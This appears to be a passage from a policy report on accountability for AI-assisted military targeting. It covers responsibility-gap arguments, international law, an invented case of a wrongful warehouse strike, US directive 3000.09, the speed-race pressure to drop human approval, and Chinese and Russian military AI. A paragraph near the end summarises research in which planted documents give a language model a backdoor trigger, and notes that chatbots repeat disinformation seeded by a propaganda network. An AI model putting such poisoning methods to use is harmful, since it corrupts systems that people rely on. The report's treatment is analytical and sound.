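So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that ignores what the person could have known. A leader who publicly takes full responsibility may also put an end to questions about everyone else. President Kennedy took responsibility for the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and his approval rating went up. Thompson also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the official who objected like the one who pushed the plan through. He wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they did so knowingly and freely, and he did not accept the excuse that somebody else would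 have done the same.

Networked software involves more people in a decision. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* discusses Svod, a Russian system that combines reports from drones and other sensors for front-line commanders. The paper warns that when AI shapes the targeting, spreading decisions across connected units can make it less clear who is responsible.

Some philosophers think that when AI is involved, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we hold makers and operators responsible for a machine because they know how it behaves and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use follows rules that nobody wrote or can fully predict. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", where no person had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed for a harm.

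Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in 2007. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could make choices they had not foreseen. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

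Both arguments rely on the machine being unpredictable, but a system that is unpredictable in each case can be quite predictable over many. A commander who strikes 1,000 targets, each with a true probability of 0.95 of being correct, can know that about 50 strikes will be mistakes, though not which ones. It seems fair to hold that commander responsible for accepting those mistakes. This leaves a responsibility gap only for kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen, which is much narrower than the gap Sparrow describes.

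Decision-support software also differs from Sparrow's aircraft in that a person approves the target. That officer may not know that the software does badly with old records, and the developer, who may know, has no control when the target is approved. A gap in accountability can therefore open even if the software never learns anything new.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish found this pattern in accounts of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public attention focused on the operators, although automation had helped to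 confuse them.

A later accident shows how hard such cases are to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television programme on a phone, but also that Uber had done too little to guard against inattention, which is predictable when someone is paid to watch a car drive itself. The driver deserved some blame but took far more of it than the people who designed the job.

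### Can responsibility disappear?

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that responsibility can move without disappearing, and thinks any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choices. Filler divides the duties by role: developers answer for limitations and biases they could have foreseen, operators for judging the situation in front of them, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions around it. Filler compares the commander to a Navy captain who is asleep when the ship collides with another. The Navy still removes the captain, because captains are supposed to build crews that can act responsibly without them.

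The captain's case shows why somebody should answer for the collision, but not that the captain behaved badly. Sparrow was looking for a person who deserves punishment, and assigning duties in advance can't guarantee that one exists. Assigning them may be enough for many other purposes, since bereaved families need an explanation and the force needs somebody with a duty to fix the problem. But an army that treats every failure in an officer's area as personal guilt will punish officers for bad luck, and they will learn to hide mistakes.

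Filler argues that people should not use a system in that setting if nobody understands it well enough to predict what it will do, and that those who decide to deploy one anyway are at fault for taking the risk. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly argue that using an opaque system can be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability may cause harm. Users who say they couldn't see how the system worked may therefore be admitting fault as much as offering an excuse. Wood and Rebera don't want to ban opaque systems, though, because they think people of good character and trained judgment can use them responsibly with a basic knowledge of what the systems do.

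Judgment can be treated as a finite resource. If so, whoever decides how many files an analyst must clear in a night also decides how much judgment is left for the last file, and should share the blame for a careless approval.

Wood's comparison of soldiers with dog handlers offers a more practical model, because the law has long dealt with harm by animals that nobody fully controls. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, pay for the damage it does even if the keeper took every care. A dog's keeper is generally liable under the Act only if the keeper knew the dog had a dangerous characteristic. An armed force could treat a new system like a tiger, paying for all the harm it causes, and a system with a long record more like a dog. In the second case, liability would depend largely on who knew that the software mistook harvesters for launchers.

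This model's main attraction is that it separates paying from blame. But it works for animals because an injured person can sue the keeper, whereas people injured by an air strike usually can't sue. American law, for instance, bars claims against the government arising from its forces' combatant activities in wartime. Without a change in such laws, victims would depend on the force to pay voluntarily.

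### What the law asks of people who plan attacks

The main rules on avoiding mistaken strikes are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch the attack if the expected harm would be disproportionate. If it becomes clear during the attack that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend it. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

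States usually read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. It may not be feasible to check a vehicle that is about to fire a missile, but there is usually time to check an old warehouse. The rule applies less clearly to software developers. An engineer who set an alert threshold eight months earlier has influenced the attack but did not plan or decide on it in the ordinary sense. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack falls only on those with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. That may include a drone operator watching the target, but not an engineer in another country who doesn't know the attack is happening.

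Whether breaking Article 57 is a crime depends partly on the person's state of mind. An officer who bombs a bus knowing that it carries only civilians acts with intent. One who sees a serious chance that it does and fires without checking is reckless. An officer who never considered the possibility, although a careful officer would have, is negligent. If the officer checked properly and the evidence was misleading, the strike was an honest mistake.

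The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it shows that the person lacked either one, so even a foolish belief that a bus carried soldiers can defeat a charge of intentionally attacking civilians. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. The UN mission that examined the Minab school strike also relied on recklessness. National military law can go further and punish negligence, for example as dereliction of duty.

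These categories are hard to apply to large numbers of strikes, and the problem grows as systems make more strikes possible. A commander who accepts an error rate of 5 per cent over 1,000 targets is almost certain to hit some wrong ones, yet believes that each individual strike is very probably correct. Criminal law normally looks at one attack at a time, so near-certainty that some strikes will be wrong does not easily establish intent in any single case.

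Command responsibility is one possible way to fill the gap. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, such as ministers, because prosecutors must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

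But Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. Software can't commit one, and an analyst who believed a false record probably hasn't either, so the commander may have had no crime to prevent. A commander's distance from the troops also makes cases harder to prove. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because they thought the trial judges had overlooked the difficulty of investigating troops he had sent to another country.

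### When no one is guilty but the state is responsible

Suppose a clerk knows that a building has changed hands, an analyst knows that lorries visit it, and a commander knows that aircraft will bomb it tonight. Someone who knew all three things might be reckless to go ahead. But none of them knows all three, and a criminal court can't treat the commander as having known what only the clerk knew.

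Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The conduct of every official body counts as the state's own, as does that of a contractor acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a call between two offices would have revealed that the building was civilian, the state may have failed to do everything feasible, even though each official's own step looked careful. It would then owe full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology, and might have to offer guarantees that the breach won't recur.

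A mistaken strike is not always a breach, however, because the duty is to take feasible precautions, and a state that took them all may still hit the wrong building. Lawyers also disagree about how far a reasonable mistake excuses a state, and about whether to treat facts scattered among its offices as if one person knew them. American company law has a precedent for doing so from 1987, when a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew.

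States often pay compensation without admitting to breaking international law. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and nobody stood trial.

### Five people and a warehouse

In an invented case, an air force bombs a warehouse that its database lists as an ammunition store. Two years earlier, a charity had taken over the building to distribute food. The strike kills 19 people who were sleeping there to be first in the morning queue.

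Five people contributed to the strike. A data officer moved 12,000 target records into a new system that had no field for the date each record was last checked. The officer asked for the field, heard it would come in the next release, and finished the import on time. A developer at the software company designed a confidence score that rose when several records agreed. Many of the records were copies of one another, so their agreement proved little. The developer put a warning about this in the manual but not on the screen.

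An analyst saw a score of 0.93 and a night video of lorries unloading, and confirmed the target within the four minutes allowed. The commander approved it along with 59 others. A week earlier, a spot check had found two wrong records in a sample of 50, and the commander had ordered staff to correct those two. The minister had demanded 60 targets a night, after cutting the record-checking team from twelve people to three. Officials had warned the minister in writing that the cut would lead to mistakes.

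| Contributor | Knew | Controlled | Could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data officer | The import would lose the dates | The import, but not the new system's design | How many records were old |
| Developer | Copied records could inflate the score | The score and the screen | Whether high scores were accurate for old records |
| Analyst | The score and the night video | The identification | Daytime video, at the cost of missing the deadline |
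| Commander | Two records in 50 were wrong | The pace, the approval and further checks | The other records on the night's list |
| Minister | Fewer staff would mean more mistakes | Staffing and the nightly demand | Whether three people could do the work |

The strike might well not have happened if any of the five had acted differently, so their shares of blame depend on what each knew and could control. The commander and the minister have the most to answer for morally. The commander had a spot check implying that two or three of the 60 targets would be wrong, and could have taken a night to look for them. The minister received a clear warning and could have reduced the demand. The developer is also to blame for putting a warning where an analyst with four minutes would never read it. The data officer at least raised the problem. The analyst was closest to the strike but had the least room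 to do better, and is therefore the most likely moral crumple zone. Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, so the minister's share does not reduce the commander's.

It would be difficult to bring a criminal case against any of them. The analyst honestly believed that the warehouse held ammunition. A prosecutor could call the commander reckless, but the commander would reply that each target was 96 per cent likely to be correct, based on the spot check. A charge of dereliction under national law would be more likely to succeed. Article 28 wouldn't make the commander or the minister liable, because none of their subordinates committed a crime.

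The state's position is much weaker. Its own spot check had exposed the problem, the warehouse could not move, and its drones could have filmed the morning queue, so it would struggle to show it had done everything feasible. Whatever a court decided, the state would owe the families an explanation and have to repair the database.

The legal result would be different if the analyst had seen daytime video of the queue and confirmed the target anyway. The analyst might then have committed a war crime. If so, the commander could be liable for failing to stop a practice that the commander should have known about, and the minister could be liable for consciously disregarding clear evidence of it.

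The person most to blame isn't always the one best placed to prevent the next mistake. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. Adding a date field might take a developer two days and would protect all 12,000 records, while recording three hours of daytime video for each night's 60 targets would take 180 hours of drone time. An air force should therefore order the date field first, even if its inquiry finds the minister most to blame.

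### What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require?

Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate a weapon must use it with care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. Realistic testing has to show that the weapon works as intended, and senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

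The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. This vagueness is reasonable when designing weapons, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs to react faster than a bomber. But it makes the standard hard to enforce after a strike. If nobody wrote down how much judgment a strike on a warehouse required, an inquiry can't easily show that four minutes was too little. Commanders could solve part of this problem by recording beforehand who must look at which evidence, and for how long.

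Even officials misread the US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against drones said that policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said of the 2012 edition, "He is simply wrong." The 2023 edition contains no such requirement either. Yet a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official placed responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". This rightly rules out blaming the software, but it leaves out the people who built it.

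The Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons are difficult to judge from outside. Breaking Defense reports that by 2019 no weapon had needed the senior review, and that the Pentagon can waive most of it for urgent military need. A law reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days. This helps Congress track exceptions but not judge how well the ordinary reviews work. In 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns that included accountability.

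The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July. No revised text appears to be public, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 edition.

The memorandum has a section on accountability, but it covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, not mistaken strikes. Another section, meant to stop companies from disabling military AI, could help establish accountability after a strike. It requires that no company be able to change a system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. If officials have to approve each material change, somebody in government should be able to say what changed and why.

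The directive's largest omission is decision support. The warehouse program proposed a target to an analyst but did not fire weapons, so the directive's senior review would not have covered it. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would address the risks of a rushed revision. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), his questions also covered targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. Just Security writes that it is also unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander.

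A clearer definition of weapons wouldn't settle every case. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may pursue them individually, and whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful attack on one of them. A revised directive could require the commander to decide before launch whether the swarm may pursue tanks that leave the formation.

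### Logs, named owners and inquiries

A useful log of the warehouse strike would include the software version and the records and scores on the screen, as well as approvals and review times. With a saved copy of the model, investigators could restore the missing date and see whether the score fell. They wouldn't need to understand the model's inner workings, and Wood and Rebera consider such understanding practically impossible for large systems.

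Logs are much better at recording clicks than decisions made elsewhere. In the warehouse case, the log would show the analyst's four minutes to the second, but not the meeting at which the minister cut the verification team or the developer's choice to leave a warning off the screen. A more detailed log could therefore lead investigators to put more blame on the analyst simply because it contains more evidence about the analyst. Investigators also need design records, test results and records of staffing decisions.

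Naming an owner for each threshold helps establish who is accountable for choices that logs don't record. Filler wants identifiable people to answer for accepting risks, trading off design features and taking operational shortcuts. For this to be fair, a threshold's owner must be able to change it and must receive regular figures on its errors. Otherwise, a major who signs for the 0.80 alert threshold could later be blamed for a setting they had no power to change. Officers also change jobs every few years, so the record should keep the names of previous owners.

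Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, is different from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. Under the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability, a person must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or parliament. The forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgment, and the person may face consequences. A complete record in a classified archive meets none of these conditions by itself.

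In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan published an investigation in The New York Times based on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from American-led air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military had documented the reports, often in detail and mostly for internal use, but none of the records she obtained contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

Independent inquiries can provide a forum for accountability, but they are often slow. In 2015, a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians. The independent commission that examined the strike did not report until January 2025, long after some of the decision-makers had left their posts.

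A British inquiry into a military aircraft accident shows that an outside review can identify responsible individuals even when several organisations shaped a decision. In 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems had prepared a file for the Ministry of Defence to show that the Nimrod was safe, and another company, QinetiQ, had advised on it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the file left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved, and that people had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. His 2009 report criticised named individuals at the ministry and both companies, and its recommendations led to a new military aviation regulator. Some of the evidence had been in the file for years, but it made no difference until an outsider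 read it critically and could question the people responsible.

An inquiry into an AI-assisted strike would need similar reach, including access to the company's tests, the saved model and the minister's papers. It could publish its findings about the organisation quickly and leave individual punishment to a separate process. Air-accident investigators commonly work this way, because people speak more freely when their answers won't be used to convict them. In the warehouse case, the inquiry could use its first report to order a search for other undated records within days, long before anyone decided whether to prosecute the commander.

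## How does competition between states affect who decides, and how fast?

Checking an old record or filming a building by daylight takes time, and commanders on either side have a reason to skip both if they expect the other side to act faster. Many strategists fear that this rivalry will push people out of military decisions even if every government would rather keep them in.

### Why each side might drop its checks

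According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, software can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing, but the loop still runs at human speed as long as a person has to decide. The piece argues that an opponent who also let the machine decide would act many times faster.

The piece's best evidence comes from cyber attacks. According to an industry tracker's estimates, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack on it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Defenders can usually undo a bad repair, but they may lose the network if they wait for a person to approve every repair. The piece accepts that the argument for acting without approval is harder to make for missile strikes, which cannot be undone.

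Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, also expects the speed of decisions to be decisive, and thinks a state gains more advantage by acting fast than by slowly developing shared norms. But Annett, who with Giordano proposed mandatory human checkpoints, wants to adjust people's role rather than remove it.

A simple game shows how the pressure works. Two states, Blue and Red, each choose whether people must approve strikes. If one state is faster, it gains 3 points and the other loses 3. A state that removes human approval also loses 1 point because it makes more mistakes. Blue's result comes first in each pair.

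| | Red keeps its checks | Red removes its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps its checks** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **Blue removes its checks** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Blue and Red face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Blue does better by removing its checks whether Red keeps its own (2 rather than 0) or removes them (−1 rather than −3). Red reasons the same way, so both remove their checks and end up with −1, although both would have had 0 if they had kept them.

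The result depends on speed mattering a lot, as it does for a ship with a missile one minute away. But if a drone needs 20 minutes to reach its target and approval takes one minute, removing approval saves less than 5 per cent of the total time. If the faster state gained only half a point and the slower one lost half a point, neither would benefit from removing its checks.

States also remove approval only if the resulting mistakes do them little harm. If each state lost 4 points by removing approval instead of 1, both would keep it. Through mistakes, a state can lose its own aircraft, scarce missiles and the support of its allies, and the worst mistakes could start a war. That war would also harm the rival, but neither state counts harm to its rival when it chooses.

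People who make the speed argument usually describe each side reacting to the other, which assumes that each can see what the other does. Satellite images can show how many launchers a rival has, but not whether an officer approved a launch. This makes no difference in the game above, because removing approval is the better choice whatever the rival does. Seeing the rival's choice matters much more if being slower is disastrous but being faster brings little, which may be closer to how nuclear-armed states see each other.

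Suppose the slower state's loss stays at 3 but the faster state's gain falls to 0.5. Blue now prefers to keep its checks if Red does, because removing them alone would leave Blue with −0.5. Let q be the probability Blue assigns to Red having removed its checks. On average, Blue loses 3q if it keeps its checks and 0.5 + 0.5q if it removes them, so removing them is better once q is above 0.2. If each state thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other has removed its checks, both will remove checks that both wanted to keep.

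The Cipher Brief piece warns that adversaries are moving toward machine speed, but it doesn't name a rival army that has stopped requiring approval for strikes. Its better point is that approval that has become a formality slows a force down without catching its mistakes. In the first game, a state with that kind of check would score −4 against a fast rival, worse than any result in the table.

### What China's armed forces write and buy

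Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the word "intelligentization" for spreading AI through everything they do. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that military journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. Many of the articles discuss how AI could speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. One major general described intelligent systems that enable "instant kills".

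The articles also discuss problems that would be familiar in an American headquarters, including scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know little about AI. They contain little about escalation or AI that escapes control. Wang and colleagues warn that academic articles may not match what units do.

Purchase requests are closer to practice. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to pick the requests out of a larger set and translate them, then read many themselves. The PLA wanted software to combine sensor data, track ships and submarines, predict political unrest from news and social media, and help commanders plan. In one request, it asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200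 miles.

Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. This looks like an army trying many things quickly and expecting some to fail. The requests don't show which projects worked or whether any unit uses the results.

Later requests name particular language models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a unit that in August 2025 wanted a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that Chinese military experts imagine using DeepSeek throughout command and intelligence, though debate continues.

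None of this establishes that the PLA has removed human approval, and its official newspaper, the PLA Daily, says that human commanders keep the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles and found that those stating this position rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The increase mainly reflects greater coverage of the subject, since articles linking AI with command roughly tripled over the same period, but the newspaper has not dropped the message as enthusiasm for AI has grown. However, the newspaper belongs to the body that runs the armed forces, and an official position is weak evidence of what a battery commander would do under attack.

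Chinese planners face the same uncertainty about the United States. They can read that Washington's unpublished targeting doctrine describes systems in which AI may start some steps, but they can't see how carefully American officers review targets. If each side judges the other by its most ambitious statements, both could easily exceed the one-in-five level of suspicion in the game.

### Does China trust its officers?

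There is good evidence that China's leaders doubt their officers' judgment. Wang and colleagues note that the PLA has identified shortcomings in its commanders, and Probasco and colleagues think the leaders' doubts make decision-support software especially attractive to the PLA. China last fought a major war in 1979, and FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) describes the PLA using computer war games and automated planning as a substitute for combat experience. Such games can give officers practice, but a simulated enemy behaves only in ways its designers thought of.

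China's leader, Xi Jinping, has also removed many senior officers. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last men at the top with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remains, and he is a specialist in discipline. Lim thinks the purges and the interest in AI both come from Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that Xi hopes machines can make up for their shortcomings.

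Lim also explains that this might fail because officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report good news. If a brigade reports that 90 per cent of its lorries work when only 60 per cent do, planning software will overestimate the number of working lorries by half. The problem is worst for software that uses reports from people, and much smaller for software that finds ships in radar images. The PLA Daily mentioned fabricated data in six articles in 2025 and 24 articles in the first half of 2026. Lim found no article connecting the fear of purges with bad data for AI, though editors may be unable to print one.

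It is less clear whether distrust will lead the PLA to centralise command. Controlling 80 aircraft from one screen makes it easier for a general to do a captain's job. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that officers still do most planning and battlefield leadership themselves instead of delegating it to sergeants, and Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* predicts that frightened officers will choose "blind obedience over critical thinking".

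Other evidence suggests that China may instead give lower-level commanders more authority. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* finds that the PLA considers it critical for front-line commanders to plan for themselves within objectives set by higher command. Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* reports a prediction that China could adopt mission command, partly because its leaders have long worried that rigid control makes the force less effective.

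The PLA may want both obedience about aims and initiative about methods. Initiative would be useful because an enemy will try to jam the links between headquarters and the front, and a unit that can't act without instructions stops when it loses contact. The rules on who may change the software's priorities when a unit is cut off would be a good sign of what the PLA has actually chosen. In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay questioned whether the PLA had the technical skill, flexibility and experience to make its AI work in a war.

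### Russia's promises and its drones

Russian statements go further than Chinese ones. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, quote a Russian prediction that AI will end uncertainty in assessing a situation and eliminate "the influence of the human factor" in military decisions. They object that some uncertainty can't be removed. For example, watching a fair coin for a year will show that it lands heads half the time, but it won't help anyone predict the next toss.

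Russia has fielded more modest systems. Front-line commanders who use its Svod system still make the decisions. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself, using a small commercial computer built around an American chip. Such a drone can keep attacking after jamming cuts its link to the pilot, which is a more convincing reason to remove the person than saving a few seconds of thought.

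Much of the evidence on Russia comes from an enemy examining drone wreckage, which shows what a drone's computer can do but not what orders its users have. For China, researchers have thousands of documents about what the army wants but very little about how it would fight.

### Attacking the data and the people who judge it

Speed is only one way to beat an opponent who uses AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if good data and clear judgment become a source of strength, enemies will attack both, and that a clever enemy will change a problem once software gets good at solving it. They offered this as a theory, without cases from war, but several such cases now exist.

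The simplest response is a decoy. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of an American rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Armies fooled human observers with decoys long before AI. But a decoy that fools an AI model will fool every copy of it until the developers retrain it, whereas a second human analyst may notice what the first missed.

Russia has laid car tyres over the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many image-recognition models have trouble recognising an aircraft covered like this. A person would still recognise it. Developers can fix the fault by adding pictures of such aircraft to the training data, so the tyres only gain the defender time, though that may be enough.

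A model can also fail because people behave in ways its training data doesn't include. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which American engineers spent several days training a detector on Marines who were walking about and not trying to fool it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach the detector unseen. All eight succeeded, some by turning somersaults and others by hiding under a cardboard box.

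Probasco and colleagues point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that models can fail even without an enemy. Models that predicted shopping, traffic and supplies began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

In war, a weapon's accuracy can collapse within weeks. Daniel Patt, a defence analyst, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, at first hit its target about 70 per cent of the time in Ukraine, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Excalibur isn't an AI system, but its decline suggests that any accuracy figure from before a war may not hold once the enemy adapts.

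There is much less evidence of enemies corrupting the training data of military models, and no well-documented wartime case is public. Laboratory work suggests it is feasible. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce nonsense whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase, and that larger models needed no more documents than smaller ones. That fault is mild and obvious. The experiment didn't test whether planted documents could make a model quietly underestimate one kind of threat, which would be harder.

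The nearest real case concerns public chatbots. A group of Russian websites called the Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year, perhaps partly so that AI systems will absorb them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of 5 per cent, mainly on topics with few reliable sources. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Either figure matters to an army that wants to predict political crises from news and social media, as the Chinese requests propose, because reliable sources are scarce early in a crisis.

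Some attacks target human judgment directly. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelensky appeared to tell soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude and Zelensky quickly answered it with a real video, but better fakes are likely. One of the Chinese requests was for a system that would collect material in at least ten languages, swap faces in videos and generate whole scenes with sound. Another was for software to detect deepfakes, which suggests that the PLA expects to be a target too.

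Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to present morally fraught targets, which better targeting software can't make easier to judge. In March 2017 an American aircraft in Mosul bombed two Islamic State snipers on a building. The American investigation concluded that the bomb set off explosives the group had stored inside, and that 105 civilians sheltering there died. The aircraft hit its intended target, and a program that found the snipers faster would not have prevented the deaths unless it had also found the civilians below them.

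Civilian deaths can divide an attacker from its allies. Hamas fought from tunnels beneath homes and public buildings in Gaza, and in August 2025 Germany, one of Israel's closest supporters, restricted exports of arms that Israel could use there. An enemy who hides among civilians is breaking the law, but the attacker still has its own duties, and foreign voters may put more blame on the attacker.

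### Longer wars or faster ones?

Many commentators expect AI to make wars faster. Goldfarb and Lindsay think it could also make them longer and less decisive, because each side will keep changing the problem and attacking the other's will. Both views could be right, as a small calculation shows.

Speed is decisive when it ends a war before the enemy has learned much. Suppose an army has to destroy 1,000 launchers and destroys 100 in the first week, but the enemy adapts so well that the number destroyed halves every week. However long the army continues, it will destroy no more than 200. If better software doubles its speed, it will destroy no more than 400, which is still too few to end the war. If the enemy didn't adapt at all, the faster army would destroy all 1,000 in five weeks.

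The war in Ukraine fits the forecast of a long war. Russia expected to take Kyiv within days in February 2022, and was still fighting three years later. Drones could find and hit a vehicle within minutes, which made it dangerous for either side to mass forces for an attack, so the speed of these strikes helped to slow the front. Drone makers and jammers kept overtaking each other, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect. But AI was only one of many causes. Minefields, artillery and foreign supplies also kept the front where it was, and most drones still had human pilots.

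The huge first wave of the American attack on Iran gave Iran little time to adapt. By July the United States was reportedly running short of targets, but a force can run short of targets without persuading the enemy's leaders to do what it wants.

Neither war can settle the question, because nobody knows how long it would have lasted without AI. But both are evidence against the speed-race argument's assumption that the side that decides fastest wins. A state that expects a long war has more reason to spend time on checks, since it will have to live with its mistakes and keep its allies.

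### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In a crisis, leaders may have minutes to decide whether to fight. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. He was right, but another officer might have passed the warning on given the same information.

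Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects policy briefs on how AI could affect decisions to use force. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear strategy, worries as much about software that assesses warnings as about software that could launch weapons. Ashley Deeks, a lawyer, warns that two states' systems might react to each other in ways that neither state intended. She also thinks a rival may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so a state should hesitate to use a system that isn't more accurate than people.

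Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful. They argue that AI could help leaders recognise that a rival is acting out of fear and that their own moves may have caused that fear. They base this on thought experiments about past crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. War games offer some evidence of what language models recommend.

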